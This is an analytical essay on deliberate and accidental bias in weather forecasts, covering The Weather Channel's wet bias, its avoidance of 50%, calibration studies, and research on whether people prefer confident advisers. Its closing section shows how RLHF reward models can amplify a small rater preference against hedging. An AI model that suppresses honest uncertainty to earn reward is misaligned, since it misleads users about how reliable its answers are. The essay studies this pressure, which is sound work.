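This simple version would make forecasts cluster at 30%, but the actual peak was at 20%. The company also rounded its numbers and applied local rules linking percentages to descriptions, which might explain the difference. Bickel and Kim write only that the bias "could be a by-product" of the tool.

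Another of the company's shortcuts should have made its forecasts too dry. It used the highest hourly chance of rain as the chance for the whole 12-hour period. The chance of rain at some point in those 12 hours is usually higher than the chance in the wettest hour, and never lower. If the hourly numbers were accurate, this shortcut could not have caused the wet bias.

In a conference version of their paper, Bickel and Kim credit the software explanation to December 2007 correspondence with Bruce Rose, a meteorologist and software designer at The Weather Channel.

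### Silver's account

The best-known evidence that the bias was intentional also comes from Rose. Nate Silver, a statistician known for his election forecasts, interviewed him for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), a popular book about prediction. A reader later quoted the relevant passage in the comments on a post at Econlib (2014), an economics website.

Silver wrote that most commercial forecasts have a wet bias, "probably deliberately so," and that it gets worse the more a forecast is aimed at consumers. In his example, when The Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance of rain, it rained about 5% of the time. He called this deliberate, said the company was willing to admit it, and attributed it to economic incentives, because people resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine. Rose told him that if the forecast was objective and had "zero bias in precipitation, we'd probably be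 in trouble."

This is fairly strong evidence that someone at the company knew about the bias and thought removing it would be unpopular, but weaker evidence about where the bias came from. In the quoted remark, Rose doesn't describe anyone raising a 5% forecast to 20%, and the word "deliberate" is Silver's.

Rose's two accounts are compatible. The editing tool could have created the bias, and the company could have chosen to leave it alone because viewers didn't mind. The company would then be responsible for the bias, even if it hadn't meant to create it. But this would differ from forecasters working out the right number and then announcing another.

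The second story is the one that spread. Cook (2012) wrote in *Accuracy versus perceived accuracy* that forecasters exaggerate small chances, "such as reporting 20% when they predict 5%." But the study's 5.5% figure was how often it rained, and Bickel and Kim had no record of what the forecasters privately believed. Gizmodo's *Why Do We Force Weather Forecasters to Lie to Us?* went further, saying that forecasters overstate the chance of rain because "we force them to."

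A commenter on Cook's post proposed a more innocent motive. When a model gives an event a very low probability, such as 1%, much of the real risk is that the model is wrong, so it is reasonable to round up. But if The Weather Channel's forecasters were doing this, they overcorrected badly, publishing 20% when the right number was about 5%.

The seasonal pattern is also consistent with both explanations. If the editing tool caused the bias, it would plausibly be worse in summer, when forecasters have more scattered thunderstorms to add and remove. It might also be worse then if the company was protecting itself from angry viewers, because more people have outdoor plans. Better evidence would be a written instruction to keep the numbers high, or a record of the chance of rain before and after each edit, together with the forecaster's own estimate.

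### A larger study in 2008–2010

Bickel, Floehr and Kim repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011). They collected 12.8 million forecasts for 734 US weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010. The forecasts came from The Weather Channel, the National Weather Service and CustomWeather, a San Francisco company that sells forecasts to other businesses.

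By then The Weather Channel's average error was mostly small, and at many ranges the company forecast too little rain on average.

| Days ahead | 2004–06, cool months | 2004–06, warm months | 2008–10, cool months | 2008–10, warm months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +2.9 | +8.6 | not studied | not studied |
| 1 | +1.4 | +6.4 | +3.2 | +0.6 |
| 2 | +1.7 | +4.9 | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| 3 | +2.2 | +4.4 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
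| 5 | +1.1 | +3.5 | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| 7 | −2.7 | +0.4 | −5.0 | −4.3 |
| 8 | +2.6 | +9.1 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| 9 | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.6 | +2.2 |

(The figures are the average forecast minus the observed frequency of rain, in percentage points.)

The warm-season error in next-day forecasts fell from 6.4 points to 0.6. Most of the bias at that range was gone before Silver's book came out, which counts slightly against the view that the company needed a wet bias to keep its viewers. However, the second study left out same-day forecasts, which had the largest short-range bias in the first study, so it doesn't show whether the company had fixed its same-day 20% forecasts.

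An average error can also be near zero because errors in opposite directions cancel. When The Weather Channel gave a 70% chance of rain for the next day, it rained 84% of the time, more often than after its 80% forecasts. In 2004–2006, 42% of its forecasts for three days ahead gave a 20% chance of rain, but in 2008–2010 it gave relatively few 20% forecasts for three to seven days ahead, although 20% was close to the base rate. Bickel and colleagues think these oddities came from easily changed company policies and had little to do with the difficulty of forecasting.

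The National Weather Service, which has no advertisers to please, was biased in the opposite direction. Its forecasts were too low on average at every range studied, by 1.7 to 6.0 percentage points. Part of this is probably an artifact, because the service generally didn't display chances below 20% and the researchers counted a blank as 0%, as most users presumably would.

Silver called the Weather Service's forecasts "admirably well calibrated," which is roughly right for the lower probabilities. In the warm season, its next-day forecasts of 20% and 30% were very close to the observed frequencies. Only the 10% and 90% forecasts passed the test for calibration, but with about 248,000 next-day forecasts in that season, even small errors fail the test. Many of the failures looked like rounding down. A forecast of 40% seemed to cover everything from 40% to 50%, so adding five points to the mid-range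 forecasts would have improved calibration.

CustomWeather also understated the chance of rain, at every range and in both seasons. Its next-day forecasts in the warm months were 6.4 percentage points too low on average, the largest average error in the study. This doesn't fit well with Silver's claim that most commercial forecasts have a wet bias, although CustomWeather is only one company and its forecasts covered 24 hours instead of 12.

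CustomWeather's forecasts more than six days ahead were extremely poor. When the researchers told the company's founder, Geoff Flint, he explained that the data for those days didn't include usable probabilities, so the company had been deriving them from predicted amounts of rain. He agreed that the method needed improvement. Someone who saw only the strange clusters of forecasts might have suspected the company of trying to sound decisive.

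### Avoiding 50%

The best-documented deliberate distortion is The Weather Channel's avoidance of forecasting a 50% chance of rain. Counts from the 2004–2006 study show that this avoidance varied with how far ahead the forecast was made.

| Days ahead | Forecasts of 40% | Forecasts of 50% | Forecasts of 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 799 | 909 | 602 |
| 1 | 907 | 833 | 877 |
| 2 | 900 | 457 | 936 |
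| 3 | 1,486 | 231 | 720 |
| 5 | 1,541 | 232 | 435 |
| 8 | 1,255 | 95 | 4,082 |
| 9 | 1,348 | 105 | 2,306 |

The company forecast a 50% chance of rain about as often as expected for the same day and the next day. Forecasts of 50% became scarce starting at two days ahead, and at eight days ahead there were 43 forecasts of 60% for every forecast of 50%. The weather wouldn't explain this, because a forecaster whose probabilities range from 40% to 60% should often forecast 50%.

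The pattern persisted in 2008–2010. The company's most common forecast for eight days ahead was a 60% chance of rain, which it gave on more than 20% of the days that turned out dry. Bickel and colleagues say the company avoided 50% intentionally, because it thought users would take 50% to mean that the forecaster didn't know. They point out that this reading is mistaken, since it rained on only about 22% of days and a 50% forecast therefore means that rain is more than twice as likely as usual.

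Bickel and colleagues cite the 2008 paper for this explanation, but that paper only observes that the company "appears to avoid" 50% and gives no reason. Both papers thank Rose for help in understanding the company's forecasts, so he may well be the source, though neither quotes him on this point. Silver reports that for-profit forecasters avoid 50% because it might seem "wishy-washy" to consumers. His account supports the explanation but isn't fully independent, because he drew on data from Eric Floehr, who co-wrote the 2011 paper.

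Silver also wrote that forecasters "flip a coin" and round 50% up to 60% or down to 40%. Coin flips would split the missing 50% forecasts about evenly, but eight days ahead, The Weather Channel issued more than three times as many forecasts of 60% as of 40%. People rarely edited forecasts that far ahead, so a rule in the software seems a more likely cause.

Other forecasters have had the same worry. According to an explainer from McGill University, forecasts in Canada never give a 50% chance of precipitation, because it seems too indecisive.

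Avoiding forecasts of 50% is the distortion with the best evidence of intent, but it was a fairly small part of the measured error. If the true chance of rain is 50%, announcing 60% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01. The Weather Channel's 60% forecasts for nine days ahead were at least 28 percentage points too high, and rounding up from 50% accounts for at most 10 of those points. The rest came from computer guidance that was far too confident.

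### Forecasts that were too sunny

An older study found the opposite of a wet bias. Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997), in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, recorded forecasts from three television stations, a newspaper and the National Weather Service in Oklahoma City from January 1994 to March 1995. They could check the rain forecasts of only two media sources, which gave a percentage for each of the next seven days. The other media sources used pictures of clouds or phrases such as "kind of crummy."

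Both of the sources checked understated the chance of rain. Across forecasts made one to seven days ahead, it rained on about 12% of the days to which they had given a 0% chance. The problem was worse for forecasts made further ahead. One source gave a 0% chance on 53% of days when forecasting one day ahead, and it rained on 4% of those days. Seven days ahead, it gave a 0% chance on 73% of days, and it rained on 20% of them. The other source's low seven-day forecasts were slightly misleading, because rain was more common after a forecast of 0% (20.0%) than after a forecast of 20% (18.8%).

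A forecaster who can't predict rain a week ahead should state the base rate, but these forecasters gave probabilities closer to zero. Brooks and colleagues suggest that the forecasters might never have checked their own results, or might have thought the public wanted something other than the most accurate forecast. They also suggest that media forecasters may care more about ratings than accuracy, but they have no evidence for this.

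The ratings explanation could account for an error in either direction, so finding an error in one direction gives it little support. Forecasts that are too wet can be explained as forecasters avoiding blame for spoiled picnics, and forecasts that are too dry as forecasters giving people the good news they want. Both could be true of different audiences, but the explanation needs a prediction that could fail, for example that the bias will be larger on days when the audience cares more about the weather.

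Raymond and Taylor (2021), in *Tell all the truth, but tell it slant*, compared weather reports in *The New York Times* in the late 19th century with the home schedule of the Giants, the local professional baseball team. When a home game was scheduled, the newspaper's own forecasts were 14.2 percentage points more likely to predict fair weather.

Baseball schedules don't affect the weather, so a forecaster interested only in accuracy would have no reason to consult them. A difference could still arise by accident if home games fell in sunnier parts of the season, so the comparison has to allow for the time of year. Raymond and Taylor conclude that the bias is consistent with a demand-driven motive, meaning the newspaper was giving readers what they wanted. This evidence is indirect, but unlike a reliability diagram, it bears on the cause of the error because it links the error to something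 readers cared about.

The forecasts in that study predicted fair weather without giving percentages, so they can't show how far off any stated probability was. They also all appeared in a single newspaper well over a century ago.

### The Kansas City figures

The most dramatic numbers in popular accounts concern local television. Silver reported that when a Kansas City meteorologist gave a 100% chance of rain, it stayed dry about a third of the time. Graph Paper Diaries' *The Signal and the Noise Chapter 4* (2016), a blog post about his book, summarizes his wider comparison, in which the National Weather Service was the most accurate, followed by The Weather Channel and then local television.

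The television figures began with a school project. The World, a public radio program, reported that a fifth-grader named Stefanie Eggleston had to monitor the weather at her home in northwest Missouri for a week. She and her father, who was interested in statistics, extended the project to seven months. They recorded the 10 p.m. news on every local network and noted the forecasts, as well as the National Weather Service's.

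That was a sensible way to collect data, and it may well have found a real effect. But the figures that circulate are second-hand percentages without the underlying counts. Forecasts of 100% are rare, so seven months of newscasts might not contain many. If there were 25 and it rained after about two-thirds of them, that share would have a margin of error of about 18 points. When the father's write-up appeared on the *Freakonomics* blog, Bad Mom Good Mom's *Frickin' Freakonomics* (2008) complained that it didn't explain its statistical methods.

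Local television forecasts may also differ a lot from place to place. Brooks and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Dennis Driscoll that compared television and Weather Service forecasts up to 36 hours ahead at a few US sites. He found no great difference in accuracy for temperature or the chance of rain. The Kansas City numbers are therefore a reason to check other stations, but they are weak evidence about television forecasters in general.

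### Practice since 2010

The Weather Channel's website and app now belong to The Weather Company, which has changed how it produces its numbers. Knudson reports in *there's a 14% chance of rain* that by August 2014 the app on his phone had begun to show values such as 14%. If other users saw the same thing, the company was no longer rounding every value to the nearest 10%, at least in the app.

In 2023 the company's own scientists described a larger change in *Global Statistical Postprocessing of Precipitation Amount at the IBM/Weather Company* (Hamill, Neilley and colleagues, 2023). The company had been blending the output of several weather models. Such models commonly predict light rain too often in the middle latitudes, so the blended forecasts were "typically biased." The company was therefore starting to correct each model using ground measurements of rain and satellite-based estimates.

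This is another technical reason for a wet bias, and it could affect any service that relies on uncorrected models. It probably doesn't explain the 2004–2006 results by itself, because Bickel and Kim found that the low-end bias appeared when people edited the forecasts. The project also suggests that the company no longer thinks unbiased forecasts would get it into trouble, if it ever did. However, Hamill and colleagues described work in progress, so their account doesn't show how much bias remains.

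The company's public evidence of accuracy is a ranking by ForecastWatch, the forecast-checking business associated with Floehr. The Weather Company (2025) announced that ForecastWatch had found it the most accurate provider in the world for 2021–2024, based on more than 600 million forecasts from 24 providers. The Weather Company commissioned the report, according to a footnote.

A commissioned report can still be right, and ForecastWatch had the data to do the job well. But the ranking doesn't show whether rain forecasts were skewed. It counts how often each provider came first on 84 measures of precipitation, temperature, cloud, wind and other variables. The claim that The Weather Company is "nearly 4 times more likely" to be the most accurate is based on these first places, so it could reflect many narrow wins. A service could come first on most measures and still forecast a 20% chance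 of rain when the right number is 5%. The announcement gives no figures for how often it rained after each stated chance, which viewers would need to know.

| Distortion | Measured size | Evidence for intent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Weather Channel overstated small chances of rain, 2004–06 | Rain after 5.5% of same-day 20% forecasts; average same-day error of +5.2 points | Moderate that the company tolerated it (Rose's remark to Silver); weak that it created it, since the editing software may have done so |
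| The Weather Channel avoided 50%, 2004–10 | 95 forecasts of 50% and 4,082 of 60% for eight days ahead in 2004–06 | Fairly strong: Bickel and colleagues call it intentional and give the company's reason |
| The Weather Channel was too extreme at long range, 2004–06 | 0% and 60% made up nearly 40% of forecasts for eight and nine days ahead | Little, apart from the avoidance of 50%; mostly unedited computer guidance |
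| The National Weather Service forecast too little rain, 2008–10 | Average errors of −1.7 to −6.0 points | None; partly due to not displaying low chances |
| CustomWeather forecast too little rain, 2008–10 | Average errors of −0.2 to −6.4 points | None |
| Two Oklahoma City media sources forecast too little rain, 1994–95 | Rain on about 12% of days given a 0% chance | Speculation by Brooks and colleagues about ratings |
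| *The New York Times* predicted fair weather for baseball, late 19th century | 14.2 points more often on home-game days | Indirect but fairly good: the error followed readers' interests |
| Kansas City television overstated certain rain | No rain after about a third of 100% forecasts (second-hand) | Silver's account only |

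## Why would an audience reward a less accurate forecast?

Bruce Rose thought that unbiased rain forecasts would get The Weather Channel into trouble. He could be right only if viewers judge forecasts by something besides accuracy. The usual suggestion is that viewers mind unexpected rain much more than unexpected sunshine. That may explain some of the inflated 20% forecasts, but a simple version of this idea doesn't fit the rest of the company's record well. Experiments also suggest that people tolerate honestly stated uncertainty better than broadcasters usually assume.

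### Consistency, quality and value

In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) named three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is agreement with the forecaster's own judgment, quality is agreement with the weather that follows, and value is the benefit to the forecast's users.

A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 5% and says 20% is inconsistent. This lowers the forecast's quality if it rains on 5% of such days, but raises it if his judgment was poor and it rains on 20% of them. The forecast's value depends on who uses it, since someone who always carries an umbrella loses nothing either way. Murphy showed by example that consistency directly affects both quality and value. He also reported that the relationship between quality and value is nonlinear, and that higher quality may not bring higher value if quality is treated as a single number.

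Researchers can measure quality from public records, and they can estimate value if they know what users stand to lose. Consistency is much harder to assess. Brooks and Doswell (1996) wrote in a study of forecasts that they couldn't say anything about it.

Popularity isn't on Murphy's list. A forecast can please people without helping them, and a television station earns money from the pleasing.

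### Hedging against a score

*Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) defines hedging as stating a probability that differs from the one the forecaster believes, and traces this usage to a 1967 paper by Murphy and Edward Epstein. This is almost the opposite of the everyday meaning, in which people hedge by adding words such as "perhaps." A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% is hedging if he says "it will rain," but not if he says "70%," however unsure he sounds. Brown quotes Murphy's view that ignoring uncertainty is "an extreme form of inconsistency" and generally does the greatest possible damage to a forecast's quality and value.

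A forecaster benefits from hedging when it improves his expected score. A proper score removes that incentive, but the audience's reaction is in effect another score, and there is no reason to expect it to be proper.

### A model of annoyance

Suppose that unforecast rain annoys people *a* times as much as a rain forecast that comes to nothing, and that annoyance grows with the square of the gap between the stated chance r and what happened. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is p, the expected annoyance is

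$$ap(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2$$

The first term is the annoyance if it rains and the second is the annoyance if it stays dry. To find the least annoying forecast, set the derivative with respect to r to zero:

$$-2ap(1-r) + 2(1-p)r = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{ap}{ap + 1 - p}$$

If a = 1, the annoyance is the expected Brier score, and the forecaster does best by saying what he believes. Otherwise he pleases the audience most by multiplying the odds of rain by a. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19 and a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, so turning the first into the second takes a = 19/4 = 4.75. That seems plausible, since plenty of people would probably mind a soaking about five times as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing.

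However, the same multiplier applies to every forecast. It turns a belief of 40% into a forecast of 76%, and 60% into 88%. Reversing the multiplier on The Weather Channel's published forecasts shows how often it should have rained after each one if this model were right.

| Same-day forecast | Rain predicted by the model (a = 4.75) | Rain observed, 2004–06 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 5% | 5.5% |
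| 30% | 8% | Roughly 24% |
| 40% | 12% | Within about 5 points of 40% |
| 60% | 24% | Within about 5 points of 60% |
| 80% | 46% | Within about 5 points of 80% |

The last three observed values follow from Bickel and Kim's finding that forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, meaning that any differences between the forecasts and the observed frequencies were small enough to be due to chance. The value for 30% is inferred from their report that those forecasts had no skill, which implies an observed frequency about halfway between 30% and the base rate of 18%.

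So the multiplier that fits the 20% forecasts fails badly for all the others. Changing how annoyance grows with the gap doesn't help much. If it grew in direct proportion, the forecaster would announce only 0% or 100%. With a = 4.75, he would announce 100% whenever he believed the chance of rain was above 1/(1 + a), or about 17%. The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts didn't fit this pattern at all.

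### Small chances heard as "no rain"

The theory would be better if it assumed that viewers get especially annoyed only when they thought the forecast had promised a dry day. Jared LeClerc, a psychologist who studied weather decisions at the University of Washington, notes that people sometimes interpret probabilities near zero as no risk (LeClerc, 2014, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*). Viewers who take "5%" to mean "no rain" would feel misled if it rained, but they would feel warned if the forecast had said 20%.

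Suppose the two kinds of error are equally annoying, except that viewers add a penalty of 1 whenever it rains after a forecast below 20%. (This doubles the annoyance of rain after a 0% forecast.) If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 5%, announcing 20% lowers the expected penalty by 0.05 and adds 0.15² = 0.0225 in ordinary annoyance, so viewers are less annoyed on average. If he believes the chance is 1%, announcing 20% lowers the expected penalty by only 0.01 and adds 0.19² = 0.036, so he should announce 1%. The break-even point is about 3%. This forecaster would announce 20% whenever he believes the chance is between 3% and 20%, and would otherwise announce what he believes.

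That is closer to what The Weather Channel published. It gave same-day chances of 0% on 4,316 occasions, 10% on 2,469 and 20% on 4,930, so forecasts of 10% were oddly scarce. But Bickel and Kim suggest that the editing software might also account for this scarcity.

The 30% forecasts slightly favor the software explanation. A forecaster worried about viewers who ignore anything under 20% has no reason to inflate a forecast to 30%, but a tool that stops lowering the chance once it reaches 29% would produce that error. This evidence is weak, since some viewers may ignore 20% as well. The National Weather Service serves much the same public and, as Bickel and colleagues noted, usually doesn't display such small chances. American audiences therefore don't force every forecaster to inflate small chances, although the Weather Service also doesn't depend on ratings.

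### What a careful user needs

Pleasing people might still be defensible if the inflated number led them to better decisions. The standard way to check is the cost–loss model, which LeClerc credits to a 1952 paper by Thompson. A precaution costs C, and rain without the precaution costs L. Taking the precaution costs C for certain, and going without it costs pL on average, so the user should act when

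$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose a roofer can cover an open roof for $100, and rain would otherwise do $2,500 of damage. Covering the roof is worth the cost when the chance of rain is above 100/2,500, or 4%. An honest forecast of 5% is enough for her to cover it, because the expected damage is $125, which is more than $100. Her threshold already accounts for the high cost of rain damage, so the forecaster doesn't need to raise the number.

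Now suppose a café owner can bring in his cushions for $10 of staff time, and rain would do $100 of damage. His threshold is 10%, so he should leave them out when the chance is 5%. If the station announces 20% instead, he brings them in. Over 100 such days, he spends $1,000 to prevent about $500 of damage.

More generally, announcing 5% as 20% changes the decisions only of people whose thresholds lie between those two numbers, and it leaves all of them worse off. So a wet bias can't benefit a user who takes the forecast at face value and decides based on his own costs. This also illustrates Murphy's point about quality and value, since the inflated forecast has a worse Brier score regardless of who uses it, but the café owner loses money by it and the roofer doesn't.

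False alarms can be expensive for people who have no say in the forecast. Next TV's *Is Your Weatherman Off the Mark?*, a 2007 trade press report, describes a day when local forecasters in Arlington, Texas, predicted downpours. A shower came, but the Texas Rangers still played their baseball game, and the team estimated that it lost $250,000 because thousands of fans stayed home.

### The case for exaggerating

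The argument for a skewed forecast is stronger if people treat it as a yes or no. Suppose the roofer ignores every forecast below 20%. Over 100 days with a true 5% chance of rain, she leaves the roof open and suffers about $12,500 in damage. Covering it every day would have cost $10,000. Announcing 20% on those days would get her to cover the roof and save her about $2,500.

People may well underreact in this way. LeClerc points out that taking a weather precaution usually means accepting a small certain loss to avoid a larger possible one. According to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, people facing losses tend to gamble. But LeClerc adds that this tendency reverses at low probabilities, so the theory doesn't clearly predict that the roofer will gamble at 5%. The idea that people hear small chances as zero supports the argument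 more directly.

Even so, exaggeration helps only people who should act at 5%. The café owner shouldn't, so if he also ignores everything below 20%, he makes the right choice at 5% by accident, and the inflated forecast leads him to the wrong one. Both of them get the same number, so a broadcaster who inflates it is in effect deciding that the roofer's losses matter more, without knowing how many viewers resemble her.

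Forecasters who issue yes/no warnings have to decide how likely an event must be before they warn people. If missing a tornado is much worse than a false alarm, it makes sense to warn people even when a tornado is unlikely, and most of those warnings will be false alarms. Murphy (1991), in *Probabilities, odds, and forecasts of rare events*, discussed this kind of overforecasting and argued that the yes/no format served neither forecasters nor users well. If forecasters give a probability instead, each user can choose their own threshold.

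Exaggeration may also stop working. LeClerc cites evidence that people judge an event less likely when they have experienced how often it happens than when they have only read a description, perhaps especially if they have had repeated false alarms. If it rains after only one in 18 of the 20% forecasts, the roofer may learn to ignore a 20% forecast too.

Very strong language doesn't guarantee action either. When Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, officials warned of "certain death," but 40% of residents didn't comply with mandatory evacuation orders. More people might have stayed after a milder warning, so the exaggeration may have helped. LeClerc says it isn't clear whether the main problem in such cases is the public's decisions or the way officials communicate the risk.

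### What broadcasters believe

Broadcasters have commercial reasons to worry about how a forecast sounds. Next TV estimated that news brought in 35% to 40% of a typical station's revenue and that weather accounted for some 30% of that, or roughly a tenth of the total. Paul Deanno, chief meteorologist at a Miami station, described "immense pressure from management" to balance what was accurate with what was promotable. Raymond Ban, an executive at The Weather Channel, said the industry was in many ways "pretending to know things that we don't know."

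Viewers seem to punish forecasters who offer less. When WFXT in Boston cut its forecast from five days to four, partly because its chief meteorologist felt more confident about the shorter one, viewers called to complain and the station soon restored the fifth day. But the viewers were asking for another day, and it isn't clear that they would have objected if its forecast had been an honest 30% chance of rain.

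Some people who lose money from false alarms push back. A group of restaurateurs in Providence, Rhode Island, compared local stations' snow forecasts with the snow that fell and presented the results to station managers. Their organizer, who had an interest in claiming success, said the forecasts became more realistic afterward.

*Broadcast Meteorology and the Supply of Weather Forecasts*, an economic study of US television stations, acknowledges that consumers find the quality of news hard to judge. But it found that stations in areas with more tornadoes invested significantly more in their own radar and in certified weathercasters, which suggests that audiences reward forecasting ability where it matters most. Investment in equipment is still weak evidence that the stated probabilities are honest, because stations can advertise a radar even if viewers can't see whether the forecasts are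 calibrated.

### Do people prefer advisers who sound sure?

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers. Each adviser judged how likely several stocks were to rise, but one was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

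Participants thought the more confident adviser knew more, and in the third experiment confidence also affected how many correct calls they thought an adviser had made. A call counted as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. Price and Stone explain this with a "confidence heuristic," in which people take confidence as a sign of knowledge and accuracy.

Trusting the more confident adviser is a reasonable heuristic when advisers are calibrated. An adviser who says 90% and is right 90% of the time is more useful than one who says 60% and is right 60% of the time. An overconfident adviser benefits when listeners assume he is calibrated too. Checking this takes a record of many forecasts and their outcomes, which few listeners keep.

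A later paper, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), complicates this result by separating an adviser's manner from the content of the advice. Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast an uncertain event. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure," but didn't dislike those who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. However, they didn't like it when an adviser who otherwise seemed confident added "probably," according to Chicago Booth's summary of the research, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

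People may rate an adviser highly without following the advice. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people follow advice, using 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In a typical study, participants first predicted the results of upcoming games, such as the total points in a football game, and then saw a statistical model's prediction. One group saw only a best guess, such as 45 points, while the other was also told there was a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. Participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's, and accurate predictions earned a bonus of up to a few dollars.

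In 11 of the 12 studies, participants were more likely to follow the advice when it came with an interval, although not every difference was statistically significant. The result held for both human advisers and statistical models, and for predictions of both sports and COVID-19 deaths. Two of the studies measured how far participants moved toward the advice. For example, someone who first guessed 50, saw a prediction of 40 and settled on 45 had moved halfway.

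Neither the quality of the advice nor information about the adviser's past performance changed the effect. This is slightly worrying, because it suggests that an interval can make poor advice more persuasive too. But the effect undercuts the commercial argument that advisers must hide their uncertainty to keep an audience.

Price and Stone's result could still hold where people can't easily check the advice. In their review of earlier research, Gaertig and Simmons say that people prefer overconfident advisers to calibrated ones "at least when accuracy feedback is not easily available." People can check a weather forecast every day, but a single wet or dry day is little evidence of whether a 20% chance of rain was the right forecast.

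How people judge a confident forecast also depends on how they think. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who did poorly on a test of reflective thinking took high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seemed to justify certainty. Advisers also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, and they could gain by lowering their average confidence if they varied it more. In Price and Stone's third experiment, people with a higher "need for cognition," meaning they enjoy thinking more, were more inclined to prefer the overconfident adviser. Enjoying thinking is different from doing well on a reflection test, but the two results are not easy to reconcile.

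Research on weather forecasts suggests that people can use and trust honest numbers. In laboratory tasks modeled on real weather and climate decisions, LeClerc found that people consistently made better decisions when forecasts included uncertainty estimates, although some formats worked better than others. In *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (2021), Susan Joslyn, who supervised that research, reports that numerical estimates such as a 30% chance helped people tell when they needed to take precautions and increased their trust in the forecast. The benefits weren't limited to highly educated people. Joslyn's explanation is that people already know forecasts are uncertain, so they find a forecast more plausible when it states the uncertainty.

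These experiments mostly compare uncertain advice with advice that sounds certain. They don't directly test whether viewers would prefer a forecaster who says 20% to one who says 5% when the right number is 5%. Rose could therefore have been right about his audience, even if people generally accept probabilities.

### Three distortions that might please

"Telling people what they want to hear" could mean at least three different changes to a forecast.

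| Distortion | Belief of 5% becomes | Belief of 50% becomes | Belief of 90% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflating the feared outcome (a = 4.75) | 20% | 83% | 98% |
| Avoiding the middle | 5% | 40% or 60% | 90% |
| Rounding up to certainty | 0% | 50% | 100% |

A forecaster might inflate the chance of rain because viewers hate getting wet, avoid 50% because it sounds like "I don't know," and round 90% up to 100% because certainty sounds expert. A forecaster could have any one of these motives without the others, and the first and third can conflict. If the chance of rain is 5%, a forecaster worried about angry viewers would raise the number, while one trying to sound sure would lower it to zero.

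The Weather Channel inflated small chances and issued too few 50% forecasts, but it didn't push its same-day forecasts of 60% to 90% toward certainty. A general wish to sound confident is therefore an unlikely explanation for the same-day errors. The Kansas City television forecasts are a better candidate for the third distortion, if the second-hand figures are right.

The confidence heuristic applies mainly to the third distortion. It doesn't explain turning 5% into 20%, because that change makes a forecaster sound less sure. Whether it explains avoiding 50% is less clear. Viewers who take "50%" as an admission of ignorance may react as Gaertig and Simmons's participants did to advisers who were "not sure."

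## Do raters and reward models prefer confident answers?

Reward models prefer confident answers in most tests. The evidence about people is weaker. Raters have rejected hedged answers slightly more often than plain ones, but some of the hedged answers were probably worse. Neither people nor reward models show much preference for emphatic words such as "certainly," so they seem to penalize hedging rather than reward emphasis. Even a slight penalty could matter, because training can amplify it.

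### How training amplifies a small preference

Suppose raters compare two versions of the same answer, one plain and one hedged with "I think," and choose the plain one 55% of the time. The reward model's training penalty for each choice, −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), is the logarithmic score from weather forecasting, applied to a different event. The σ term is in effect a forecast of how likely raters are to choose one answer over the other. Since the logarithmic score is proper, the average penalty is lowest when that forecast equals the actual frequency. If d is the plain version's lead in reward, then

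$$\sigma(d) = 0.55 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \log\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

Developers then train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. (Without the penalty, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well.) If π₀ is the starting model and π the new one, training maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

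The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the cost of moving. The best possible new model is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The two-version case shows where this comes from. Let h be the share of answers that the model hedges and h₀ the share before training. Hedging costs d in reward, so training maximizes

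$$-dh - \beta\left[h\log\frac{h}{h_0} + (1-h)\log\frac{1-h}{1-h_0}\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives

$$\frac{h}{1-h} = \frac{h_0}{1-h_0}\, e^{-d/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, the last factor is about 0.13. For a model that hedged half the time, the odds of hedging fall from 1:1 to about 0.13:1, so it now hedges about 12% of the time.

The forecaster who minimized viewers' annoyance also multiplied the odds by a constant. Here the constant is the raters' odds of choosing the hedged version, 45 to 55, raised to the power 1/β. When β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, so even a mild preference has a large effect.

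| β | Share of answers hedged after training (50% before) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 2% |
| 0.01 | Practically none |

The smallest values in the table are plausible, since Leng and colleagues started their PPO training with a coefficient of 0.05 for one model and 0.01 for another. But the example assumes a perfectly fitted reward model and full optimization, which real training lacks. Leng and colleagues made a single pass through about 20,000 prompts with very small adjustments at each step, which probably left their models well short of the optimum. A badly fitted reward model could also make the gap larger or smaller than the raters' choices justify.

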